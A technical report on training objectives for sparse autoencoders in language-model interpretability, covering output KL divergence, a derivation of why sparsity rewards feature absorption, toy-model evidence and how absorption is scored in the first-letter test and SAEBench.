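# Training objectives for sparse autoencoders beyond sparsity: output KL divergence, parameter-space criteria and feature absorption

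## What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. SAEs are usually trained to reproduce the activity accurately while using few parts on any given input. Using few parts, called sparsity, is supposed to make the parts understandable, but it also has side effects, which motivate most proposals to change how SAEs are trained.

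### Activations, latents and the dictionary

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation vector, which later layers use in their computations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each vector has 2,304 numbers.

Finding the texts that strongly activate a single neuron and looking for what they have in common mostly fails to explain what the neuron represents, because models seem to store more features than they have neurons. They seem to do this by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. A single neuron then takes part in many features and responds to unrelated inputs.

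An SAE looks for the directions instead. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, writes the standard version in two lines:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, and the first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix $W_E$ is a direction, and its dot product with $x$ measures how far the activation points in that direction. The encoder adds an offset from $b_E$ to each product, and the ReLU function sets negative results to zero. The output $h$ is a long list with one entry per hidden unit, or latent. A latent is off when its entry is zero.

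The second line is the decoder. Each latent has one column of $W_D$, which is also a direction in the model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each column by the strength of its latent, then adds up the results and a fixed offset $b_D$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The set of columns is often called a dictionary, and it deliberately has more columns than the activation space has dimensions. Karvonen's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have about 65,000 latents for those 2,304 numbers.

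A latent is a unit in the SAE, while a feature is a property of the input, such as being about an animal, that someone hopes the latent tracks. Many papers use one word for both. It takes experiments to tell whether a given latent tracks the feature on its label, and much of the trouble with SAEs comes from latents that don't.

### The standard loss

Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible over millions of activations. In the classic form the loss is

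$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction; averaged over the data, it is the mean squared error, or MSE. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Without this penalty, a network with 65,000 latents for 2,304 numbers could reconstruct almost perfectly in countless ways, nearly all of them useless for interpretation. Preferring the sparse ones rests partly on an assumption, because the loss doesn't measure whether anyone can understand a latent. *Methodological disaster zone*, a discussion of SAEs on Stanford University's website, explains that researchers want few active dimensions because they think such representations will be easier to interpret.

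There are three common ways to impose sparsity, and they differ in what exactly they discourage.

The L1 penalty in the formula above is the sum of the latents' strengths. Gradient descent can work with it directly, because weakening any active latent even a little reduces the penalty. But the penalty also weakens latents that should be active. If a latent has a decoder column of length one, the true strength of its feature in an input is 1, and $\lambda = 0.2$, then the loss is $(1-h)^2 + 0.2h$. The loss is 0.20 at the correct value, $h = 1$, but its minimum is 0.19, at $h = 0.9$. The trained SAE therefore underestimates every such feature by ten per cent. This bias is called shrinkage.

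The network can also halve a latent's L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the latent's strength and doubling the length of its decoder column. SAE training therefore needs some rule about column length. Karvonen multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its column, so this rescaling no longer lowers the penalty. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, resets every column to length one after each batch of training data.

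TopK drops the penalty. The encoder computes its values as before, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Because this guarantees sparsity, the loss can be the reconstruction error alone, although many implementations add a small term to revive latents that have stopped firing. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied this older idea to language models on a large scale and reported a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, with less tuning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which applies SAEs to reasoning in language models, uses TopK to avoid shrinkage, because no penalty reduces the activations of the $K$ selected latents.

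JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty is the number of active latents, regardless of how strong they are. This count is hard to train on because a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change it, so the gradient is zero. JumpReLU therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces the true gradient with a substitute during training.

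Suppose the encoder gives four latents the values 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5. An SAE with plain ReLU keeps the first three, and its L1 penalty is 3.2 times $\lambda$. TopK with $K = 2$ keeps 2.0 and 0.9 and has no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 keeps the same two, but its penalty depends on the number of active latents, so it would be the same if their values were 20 and 9.

Sparsity still shapes what a TopK SAE learns, even though its loss has no sparsity term. Only $K$ latents can be active on each token, so representing the same content with fewer of them leaves room for other content, which improves the reconstruction.

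### Measuring the result

Two numbers describe most SAEs. The first, L0, is the average number of latents active on one token. Suppose that half the tokens in a text have nothing to do with animals, 40 per cent concern an animal other than an elephant, and 10 per cent concern an elephant. An SAE with one latent for "animal" and one for "elephant", each active on every token that concerns its concept, has no active latents on the first group, one on the second and two on the third. Its L0 is 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6. Real values are larger, but still small compared with the total number of latents. Karvonen tests SAEs with 20, 40, 80 and 160 active latents out of 65,000.

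The second number is the increase in the language model's cross-entropy loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations at one layer. Cross-entropy loss is the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A researcher records this loss on some text, then runs the model on the same text again with the reconstructions substituted, so that the later layers compute from them. The loss nearly always goes up. The increase estimates how much of the information the model uses is missing from the reconstructions, and Karvonen calls it the primary metric for SAEs.

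There is less agreement on how to scale that increase in loss. One common method is to compare it with the increase caused by replacing the activations with zeros. On that scale, the largest SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with 16 million latents, scores 98.2 per cent when substituted into GPT-4. However, even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale, because zeroing out a layer damages the model so severely. The paper's preferred measure is the amount of training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 with the same SAE in place performs like a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

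Researchers train the SAE on squared error at one layer but grade it on how it affects the model's predictions. An SAE with low squared error can still change those predictions a lot, because squared error treats every direction in activation space alike, while some directions affect the model's output more than others. An error along a direction that decides between two next words can change the output completely, while an error of the same length along a direction that no later layer uses has no effect.

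Within one family of SAEs, squared error is a decent guide to how much an SAE damages the model's predictions, but it is a worse guide across methods. With L0 fixed and only the size of the SAE changing, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found a clean power law linking the two. But TopK SAEs beat earlier designs by more on the model's predictions than on squared error.

### KL divergence and its two uses

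If the model's predictions are what matters, an obvious move is to train on them, and the usual tool for that is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ is from another, $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". It gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with its original activations, and 0.6 and 0.4 with an SAE's reconstruction in their place. The first token contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.365 to the KL divergence and the second contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = −0.139, for a total of 0.226. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions match. Swapping the two distributions in the calculation changes the result to 0.311.

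The same example shows how KL divergence relates to the increase in cross-entropy. If the next token in the text is "yes", the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.511. If it is "no", the loss falls from 2.303 to 0.916, and the damaged model looks better than the intact one. Weighting the two changes by the original model's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, gives an average increase of 0.226 again. KL divergence is thus the average increase in cross-entropy on text drawn from the original model's predictions. It has a practical advantage for training because it compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, while cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next. An SAE therefore cannot lower KL divergence by accidentally making the model predict the text better.

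The term "KL divergence" also has an older, different use in work on sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders from before the era of language models often had a penalty on each hidden unit's average firing rate. The designer picks a low target rate, such as 0.05, and the penalty is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with that probability and a coin that lands heads as often as the unit fires. In the animal example, if we treat latents as either on or off, the "elephant" latent fires on a tenth of tokens and incurs a penalty of 0.017. The "animal" latent fires on half of them and incurs a penalty of 0.495, about thirty times as much.

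This older term is a sparsity penalty, so adding it to an SAE would increase the pressure for sparsity. It compares firing rates inside the autoencoder without using the language model's output, and it most heavily penalizes latents for general features, which should fire often. Output KL divergence is the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the SAE. It measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions, regardless of how many latents are active.

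### The proposal to look beyond sparsity

A forum post from the winter 2024–25 cohort of MATS (the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains new researchers in AI safety) very briefly mentions using output KL divergence to counter the side effects of sparsity. The post is mostly a proof sketch about feature absorption, a failure identified and named in *A is for Absorption*. In feature absorption, a latent for a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a latent for a more specific feature activates instead. The sketch concludes that the sparsity penalty directly rewards absorption in a simplified SAE. The post argues that researchers should therefore stop optimising features for sparsity alone, since a latent labelled "deception" that fails to activate on certain kinds of deception could mislead more than it helps.

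As to what should come instead, the post gives KL divergence and "parameter-space related directions" as starting points, in a parenthesis. It writes down no objective for either and reports no experiment. (It is a little more forthcoming about a different remedy, an SAE design that forces the earliest latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves.)

Output KL divergence replaces or supplements the first term of the loss, so that a reconstruction counts as accurate if it preserves the model's predictions. End-to-end training uses this divergence throughout, but the SAE still has its L1 penalty or its limit of $K$ latents. Parameter-space methods split up the model's weights instead of its activations, and they are generally still designed so that few pieces are needed on any one token.

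If the pressure for sparsity causes absorption, as argued in the proof sketch, then the proposed objective, which leaves that pressure in place, must reduce absorption indirectly. A latent that fails to fire on some inputs containing its feature may harm the model's predictions in ways that squared error doesn't capture, or the pieces of a weight matrix may not substitute for one another the way latents do. The post contains no argument for either possibility.

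## Feature absorption and why sparsity rewards it

Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes one for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 in this SAE looks like a detector for tokens that start with S. It fires on most of them, but not on "short".

The model can spell "short", and a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activation vectors, can detect that the word starts with S. The activation therefore contains this information. If the SAE reconstructs that information, some latent other than 6510 must supply it.

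*A is for Absorption* traced it to latent 1085, which fires on variants of the word "short". This latent's decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That is about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

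To test whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers prompted it for the first letters of words. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. For the word "short", zeroing latent 1085 had a far larger effect than zeroing any other latent. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared.

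In feature absorption, a latent that seems to track a general feature (the parent) fails to fire on some tokens that have that feature, because the latent for a more specific feature (the child) carries the parent's direction there. Every token that has the child feature also has the parent feature, just as every "short" token starts with S. If a latent misses a token for another reason, such as noise, that isn't absorption. A later section describes how researchers turn this distinction into a score.

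### Splitting and shrinkage

Feature splitting is another fault of SAEs that is easy to confuse with absorption. In feature splitting, one broad latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, a layer 0 SAE from Gemma Scope has one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase l and another for those that start with a capital L. Combining the two gives a detector for the letter. Combining latents is much harder after absorption, because the missing cases of "starts with S" are in latents such as "short", whose labels don't indicate that they also encode the first letter.

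*A is for Absorption* treats absorption as a harmful kind of splitting, and ordinary splitting as often tolerable for interpretability researchers. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about ordinary splitting, and in *C²R* they propose a training penalty against both. They argue that when "mathematics" splits into "algebra" and "geometry", the general concept that the model actually uses is harder to see, and the dictionary devotes several latents to variations of one idea.

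Shrinkage is a bias in how strongly a latent fires, caused by the L1 penalty. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives an example with $\lambda = 1$ in which the SAE reconstructs a feature at half its true size.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured shrinkage by recording which latents an SAE selected for each input and then re-optimising only the strengths of those latents. For an L1 SAE, this raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91 per cent of the reconstruction gap. For a TopK SAE, the average strength didn't change. This procedure can't repair absorption, because it never switches on a latent that was off.

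For the same reason, fixing shrinkage may not fix absorption. In the gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, one part of the encoder determines which latents fire and another estimates their strengths. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part, so it no longer penalizes the strengths. But absorption arises in the selection of which latents fire, and the penalty still pushes that selection to be sparse.

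### Absorption in the animal-elephant example

The example from the previous section shows why this pressure has this effect. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the model's directions for "animal" and "elephant", which are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation is 0 on tokens unrelated to animals, $f_1$ on tokens about any animal other than an elephant, and $f_1 + f_2$ on tokens about an elephant.

The MATS proof sketch and *A is for Absorption* both consider a family of SAEs that differ in a single number $\delta$, the level of absorption, which runs from 0 to 1. The SAEs have no offsets, and their two latents have these directions:

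- "animal": encoder $f_1 - \delta f_2$, decoder $f_1$
- "elephant": encoder $f_2$, decoder $f_2 + \delta f_1$

At $\delta = 0$, each latent has exactly the direction of its feature. As $\delta$ grows, the encoder of the "animal" latent responds less to elephants, and the decoder of the "elephant" latent adds more of the "animal" direction to make up for it. Taking dot products and applying the ReLU gives the following values.

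| Token | Probability | "Animal" latent | "Elephant" latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another animal | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ |
| Elephant | 0.1 | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$ |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row for any $\delta$. On an elephant token, the "animal" latent supplies $1-\delta$ of the animal direction $f_1$ and the "elephant" latent supplies the remaining $\delta$. This works because an elephant is always an animal. If elephants sometimes appeared without the animal feature, the "elephant" latent's decoder would add some of $f_1$ where it doesn't belong.

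The average L1 cost, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \big((1-\delta) + 1\big) = 0.6 - 0.1\,\delta$$

The expected sparsity penalty falls from 0.6 with no absorption to 0.5 with full absorption ($\delta = 1$), where the "animal" latent fires on every animal except elephants. The squared error is zero throughout, so no other term in the loss offsets this reduction. In general, the penalty falls by the probability of the child feature, here 0.1, so absorbing a common child reduces it more than absorbing a rare one.

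### Does the argument survive other penalties?

The derivation covers only the plain L1 penalty. The checks in the next five paragraphs are original to this report and use only the definitions above.

The forum post with the proof sketch extends the result to a family of penalties called $L_p$ norms, which raise each strength to the power $p$, add the results and take the $p$-th root. It gives the norm on an elephant token as $(2-\delta)^{1/p}$, but the two strengths are $1-\delta$ and 1, so the correct norm is $\big((1-\delta)^p + 1\big)^{1/p}$. The two formulas agree when $p = 1$ and, for any $p$, at $\delta = 0$ and $\delta = 1$. Otherwise they differ. For example, with $p = 2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the post's formula gives 1.225 and the correct value is 1.118. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion, because the correct norm also falls throughout as $\delta$ increases from 0 to 1.

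Partial absorption, by contrast, does not reduce an L0 penalty. Both latents are active on an elephant token for every $\delta$ below 1, so L0 stays at 0.6 and drops to 0.5 only when absorption is complete. This raises the question of how training would reach complete absorption.

Reconstruction error can push a TopK SAE toward absorption. If the SAE may use only one latent per token, then on an elephant token it keeps the "elephant" latent, with strength 1, and drops the "animal" latent, with strength $1-\delta$. The reconstruction then lacks $(1-\delta)f_1$, and the squared error averaged over all tokens is $0.1(1-\delta)^2$. This error falls smoothly from 0.1 to zero as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so gradient descent can reach full absorption. In this example, the pressure would disappear if the SAE could use two latents per token. In a real SAE, it comes from all the other features that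 compete for the $K$ places.

Absorption lowers the penalty less if the penalty scales with the length of each latent's decoder column, as in Karvonen's SAEs. At full absorption, the "elephant" latent's column is $f_1 + f_2$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$. The penalty on an elephant token is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so full absorption lowers the average over all tokens from 0.6 to about 0.541, a reduction of 0.059 instead of 0.1.

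Absorption still gives a lower loss when shrinkage is included. With $\lambda = 0.2$, unit-length columns, and strengths chosen to minimise the sum of squared error and penalty, the total loss is 0.103 with absorption and 0.114 without it.

Jin and colleagues prove a more general version for any strengths of parent and child. They take perpendicular unit vectors for the parent and child, with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$, and move a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's strength into the child's latent. The parent's latent then fires at $(1-\delta)z_1$ and the child's at $\sqrt{(\delta z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$. The sum of these is always less than $z_1 + z_2$, because the hypotenuse of a right triangle is shorter than the other two sides combined. When both strengths are 1, the sum is the same expression as in the check on decoder length.

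Their lemma states that L1 and TopK both strictly favour absorption when reconstruction is equally good. For TopK, however, the proof compares only the two extremes, no absorption (two active latents) and full absorption (one). The formula for the mixed decoder direction also has its weights swapped, but this doesn't affect the sparsity comparison.

Because a single decoder column has a fixed direction, it can reconstruct a parent and child feature together as well as two separate columns can only if the ratio of their strengths is the same on every token. In real features, this ratio probably varies.

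### What happens in toy models

*A is for Absorption* tested the argument by training small SAEs on artificial data with known features. The first set-up used four perpendicular features of strength 1 in a 50-dimensional space, and an L1 SAE with four latents. One feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs and the other three in 5 per cent each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly.

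The researchers then let the second feature occur only alongside the first, while keeping its overall rate at 5 per cent. Absorption appeared, as the derivation predicts. The parent's latent fired only when the child was absent, and the decoder column of the child's latent combined both directions. The two unrelated features were unaffected. In a forum write-up of the same experiment, the child's latent fired at 1.42 when both features were present, which is close to $\sqrt{2}$, the length of the sum of the two directions.

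Slightly varying the parent's strength produced what the researchers call partial absorption. With parent and child both at strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's latent at only 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred alone. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.90, its latent fell to 0.12, and at 0.75 it switched off. The child's latent hardly changed. In effect, it supplied a fixed amount of the parent's direction, about 0.78 by these figures, and the parent's latent added whatever was missing. Absorption was incomplete, as expected when the strengths don't keep a fixed ratio, but the parent's latent was still nearly useless as a measure of the parent whenever the child was present.

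Imperfect co-occurrence weakened absorption but did not remove it. In one experiment, the child feature appeared with its parent 95 per cent of the time and alone the other 5 per cent. When both were present, the parent's latent still fired, but too weakly, at 0.67. The forum write-up repeated this experiment with two penalty weights. The lower weight gave a similar result. At four times that weight, the parent's latent switched off whenever the child was present, and when the child occurred alone, its latent fired at 0.70 in the combined direction. The SAE then reconstructed half of the child and half of a parent that wasn't there, because the greater sparsity reduced the loss by more than this error increased it.

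To test absorption without an L1 penalty, the researchers used batch TopK, which allows an average of $K$ active latents per input across a batch instead of exactly $K$ on each. There were 12 features, and $K$ was 2. The parent was present in 40 per cent of inputs and the child in 60 per cent of those, while the other ten features each had a probability of 0.15. These probabilities give an average of 2.14 features per input, so a faithful solution would slightly exceed the limit, whereas full absorption needs an average of only 1.90 latents and fits within it. Absorption again showed up clearly. The experiment shows that TopK can cause absorption, but not whether it does so when $K$ is large enough for a faithful solution.

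The forum write-up also reports a test of tied weights as a remedy, where each latent must use the same direction for its encoder and decoder. This rules out absorption, which requires the two directions to differ. At $\delta = 1$, for example, the "animal" latent has encoder direction $f_1 - f_2$ and decoder direction $f_1$. If the "elephant" latent used $f_1 + f_2$ for both, it would also fire on cats and dogs, which would make the reconstruction worse.

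With tied weights, the small SAE recovered the true features despite the hierarchy. It also recovered them when ten features were represented in nine dimensions, where the directions can't all be perpendicular, but the reconstruction was no longer exact. The write-up includes no test of tied weights on a language model, where the loss of accuracy might be larger.

### Lower loss doesn't guarantee that training gets there

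The derivation compares SAEs within one family and shows which has the lowest loss. In the small toy models, training ended up close to that solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a different result in a more crowded setting.

That experiment used 256 features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs. A chosen share of the pairs were nested, with a parent and a child feature, and the features in the other pairs were independent. With no nested pairs, about eight features were present at a time. Plascencia trained 200 L1 SAEs under ten combinations of penalty, dictionary size and share of nested pairs. For each SAE, he checked whether the decoder contained all the true features, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and whether any column merged two features, as full absorption would produce.

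No SAE recovered all the features, and none contained a merger, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the share of latents the SAEs used was 10 to 28 times what the data required, and most of their directions weren't close to any true feature. Training one group of SAEs for twice as long made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with small batches as is usual in practice, also produced no mergers or full recoveries.

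Plascencia points out that the minimum of the exact objective is known to merge two nested features, so these SAEs didn't reach the corresponding minimum. The result isn't evidence against absorption in language models, which *A is for Absorption* found in every SAE it examined. But it does mean that the proof can't establish whether an actual SAE absorbs a feature. The lower loss favours absorption during training, but we have to examine the SAE to find out whether it occurred.

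### Another event with the same name

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" to mean the collapse of several child features into a shared family direction. In the typical case, a dictionary has a latent for "fruit" but none for "apple", "banana" or "pear".

They give each child the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the family direction and $r_i$ is what sets that child apart. The $r_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other, so $\alpha$ measures how distinctive the children are. Suppose $k$ children are present in one input, and the penalty is $\lambda$ for each active latent. An SAE with a latent for every child reconstructs the input exactly and pays $\lambda k$. An SAE with only the family latent pays $\lambda$, plus a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$ for everything it leaves out. The second is at least as cheap when $\lambda$ reaches

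$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three children present and $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is $\lambda = 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the family latent gives a loss of 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the separate latents. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the separate latents give the lower loss, 0.9 compared with 1.05.

This is close to the reverse of what happens with "short", where the child keeps its latent, the parent's latent fails to fire when the child is present, and the reconstruction can remain perfect. In the fruit example, the parent's latent survives, the children lose theirs, and the reconstruction no longer distinguishes an apple from a pear. The formula also requires at least two children at once. With $k = 1$, as in the animal-elephant example, keeping a separate latent gives a lower loss at any penalty, so the boundary predicts no collapse, even though an L1 penalty rewards absorption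 in the usual sense in that case.

Zhang and colleagues make this distinction in an appendix, where they say their theorem doesn't predict the kind of absorption found in "starts with S". They associate that kind with L1 training, although the batch TopK experiment produced it without an L1 penalty.

The evidence for the boundary is good in artificial data and less direct in language models. TopK SAEs trained on artificial families matched the predicted crossover to within one step of the sparsity limit in 12 of 16 settings. For SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-160m, the preregistered measure gave the opposite of the predicted result. A second measure, developed afterward and based on decoder directions, gave the predicted ordering on held-out word families. Either way, a training method that prevents children from collapsing into their parent may do nothing for a parent latent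 that misses some of its children.

### Absorbed latents as detectors

Absorption matters most to someone using a latent as a detector. At full absorption, the "animal" latent in the example has no false alarms and detects 80 per cent of animal tokens, but it misses every elephant. If elephants made up only one per cent of animal tokens, the latent would detect 99 per cent and still miss every elephant, so a high overall detection rate is weak evidence that a latent detects any particular kind of case.

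Absorption is hard to notice because researchers usually label a latent by looking for what the texts on which it fires most strongly have in common. Those texts can show false alarms, but not cases where the latent should have fired and didn't. Latent 6510 has an F1 score of 0.81 on the first-letter task, where F1 accounts for both kinds of error and 1 is perfect. Across Gemma Scope, *A is for Absorption* found no SAE whose first-letter latents performed as well as linear probes. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be right when they fired but missed many cases, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms.

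The SAE still contains the missing information, so adding the right child latents to the detector would recover it. This is feasible for first letters, because anyone can check how a word is spelled. Properties such as deception have no comparable check, and a researcher with enough labelled examples to find the cases the detector misses could use them to train a probe instead.

Interventions on latents have a related problem. Setting the "animal" latent to zero removes the animal direction from the reconstruction of a cat but not from that of an elephant. Setting the "elephant" latent to zero to test the role of "elephant" also removes the animal direction from the reconstruction of an elephant. Partial absorption can mislead too, because a latent that fires at 0.22 instead of 1.00 counts as active in a tally of firing latents but would fall below the threshold of most practical detectors.

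## How absorption is measured

Measuring absorption requires a property that the model represents, a label for whether each token has it, and a way to distinguish absorption from other kinds of misses. *A is for Absorption* uses a word's first letter as the property because a program can determine the label from the spelling and Gemma-2-2B identifies first letters well regardless of word length.

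### The first-letter test

The test uses tokens made up only of English letters, with an optional leading space. The researchers put each token in a prompt after a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ask the model for the token's first letter. They record the model's activation at that token. They train the probes on 80 per cent of the tokens and keep the rest for evaluation.

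The absorption test starts by training a linear probe for each letter with logistic regression. The probe gives the letter's direction in activation space. It also sets a fair standard, because the test ignores any token the probe gets wrong.

The researchers then use k-sparse probing to find the latents that track the letter. They train a second probe on the SAE's latents instead of the activations, keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and train a classifier on those alone. They increase $k$ from 1, and if an added latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they treat it as part of an ordinary split and add it to the letter's main latents. For the split between lowercase and capital L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01.

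The researchers then collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires. If a letter has more than 200 of these, they sample 200. For each token, they estimate the effect of zeroing each latent, as in the test on "short" in the previous section. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions:

- its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025;
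- its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent.

The "short" latent passes easily, with an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect is well below 0.5. The absorption rate for a letter is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers chose all three thresholds by inspecting the data. They judge that any value from 0.01 to 0.05 would work for the F1 increase, between 0 and 0.05 for the cosine similarity, and from 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead over the next latent.

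"A is for Absorption" ran the test on the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and on SAEs trained for the paper on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama SAEs included TopK versions. Absorption occurred in all of these SAEs. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. It also differed widely between letters, but had no obvious pattern by layer.

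These rates are probably too low, as the paper acknowledges. The test doesn't count partial absorption, where the main latent still fires but only weakly. It also doesn't count cases where several latents share the missing direction and none dominates. The test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. By then the model has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, where it answers, so zeroing a latent at the word has almost no effect.

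### SAEBench's version

Most later papers use a modified score from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a public suite of eight tests for SAEs. This score drops the ablation step, counts partial absorption, and allows any number of latents to share the absorbed direction. An appendix to *A is for Absorption* had already outlined all three changes as options.

SAEBench finds the probe direction and the main latents in nearly the same way, then measures how much each latent contributes along the probe direction. A latent's contribution is its strength multiplied by the dot product of its decoder column and the probe direction. For one token, let $T$ be the length of the model's own activation along the probe direction, $M$ the total contribution of the main latents, and $A$ the total of all positive contributions from other latents. If $M$ is less than $T$, the main latents fall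 short, and the token's score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

Otherwise its score is zero. The SAE's absorption score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Without the ablation step, the score can be used at every layer, but it is weaker evidence of absorption. It shows that another latent adds the letter's direction to the reconstruction, but not whether the model uses that contribution to spell the word.

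Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus the score, so higher is better, as in their other tests, but *Feature Hedging* (2025) and many other papers report the score itself, so lower is better. The software also produces two versions of the score, which *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes. The mean absorption fraction is the average described above. The full absorption rate counts only tokens where the main latents are inactive and a single latent aligned with the probe carries nearly all of the letter's direction, so it is closer to the original test.

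### A worked score

Both tests can be applied to the animal-elephant example. The probe direction is $f_1$, the direction for "animal", and the "animal" latent is the only main latent. On an elephant token, the model's activation has length $T = 1$ along the probe direction. The "animal" latent contributes $M = 1 - \delta$ and the "elephant" latent contributes $A = \delta$, so the token's score is $\delta$. On any other animal token, the "animal" latent contributes $M = 1$, so the score is zero. Elephants make up a fifth of animal tokens, so the average score over animal tokens is $0.2\,\delta$.

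| Level of absorption $\delta$ | "Animal" latent on an elephant | SAEBench score | One minus the score | Original absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The original test gives zero in the middle row because the "animal" latent still fires.

The last row holds only if the "elephant" latent is left out of the set of main latents, but the rule for splits would include it. At full absorption, the "animal" latent alone has an F1 of 0.89 because it misses every elephant. Adding the "elephant" latent raises F1 to 1. This increase of 0.11 is well above the threshold of 0.03, so both tests would treat the pair as an ordinary split and report no absorption.

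More generally, if the absorbed child accounts for a share $c$ of the parent's cases and detection is otherwise perfect, adding the child's latent raises F1 by $c/(2-c)$. This exceeds 0.03 when $c$ is above about 6 per cent. The rule does little harm in the first-letter task, where each child is typically a single word among the many that start with the same letter, but it could miss severe absorption when a parent has a few large children.

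### Misses and contributions that blur the score

A low absorption score doesn't mean that a latent is a reliable detector. In SAEBench's formula, $A$ is zero when other latents contribute nothing, so words that only the main latent should have caught add nothing to the score when it misses them. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with ten words, where the main latent misses three and other latents cover those three, for a score of 30 per cent. The paper adds that the score would flag a bad collapse if no other latent covered the three words, but under SAEBench's formula those misses wouldn't raise the score.

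The score can also indicate absorption where there is little or none. SAEBench has thresholds for how closely a latent must align with the probe and how much it must contribute to count as absorbing, but Karvonen and colleagues set both so low that they exclude no latent with a positive contribution. Suppose shrinkage reduces the main latent's contribution from 1 to 0.9, while unrelated latents contribute +0.2 and −0.1 along the probe direction. The contributions still sum to 1, and the main latent fires at nearly full strength. But the formula ignores the negative contribution, so the token's score is 0.2/1.1, or 0.18. An objective that only removes shrinkage could therefore improve the score.

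In a TopK SAE, the main latent can also be inactive on a token it responds to, because $K$ other latents respond more strongly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this rank interference. SAEBench's formula counts it as absorption too if the active latents happen to point slightly towards the probe direction. The full absorption rate is less affected by both problems because it requires one dominant latent.

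### Comparing SAEs at equal sparsity and width

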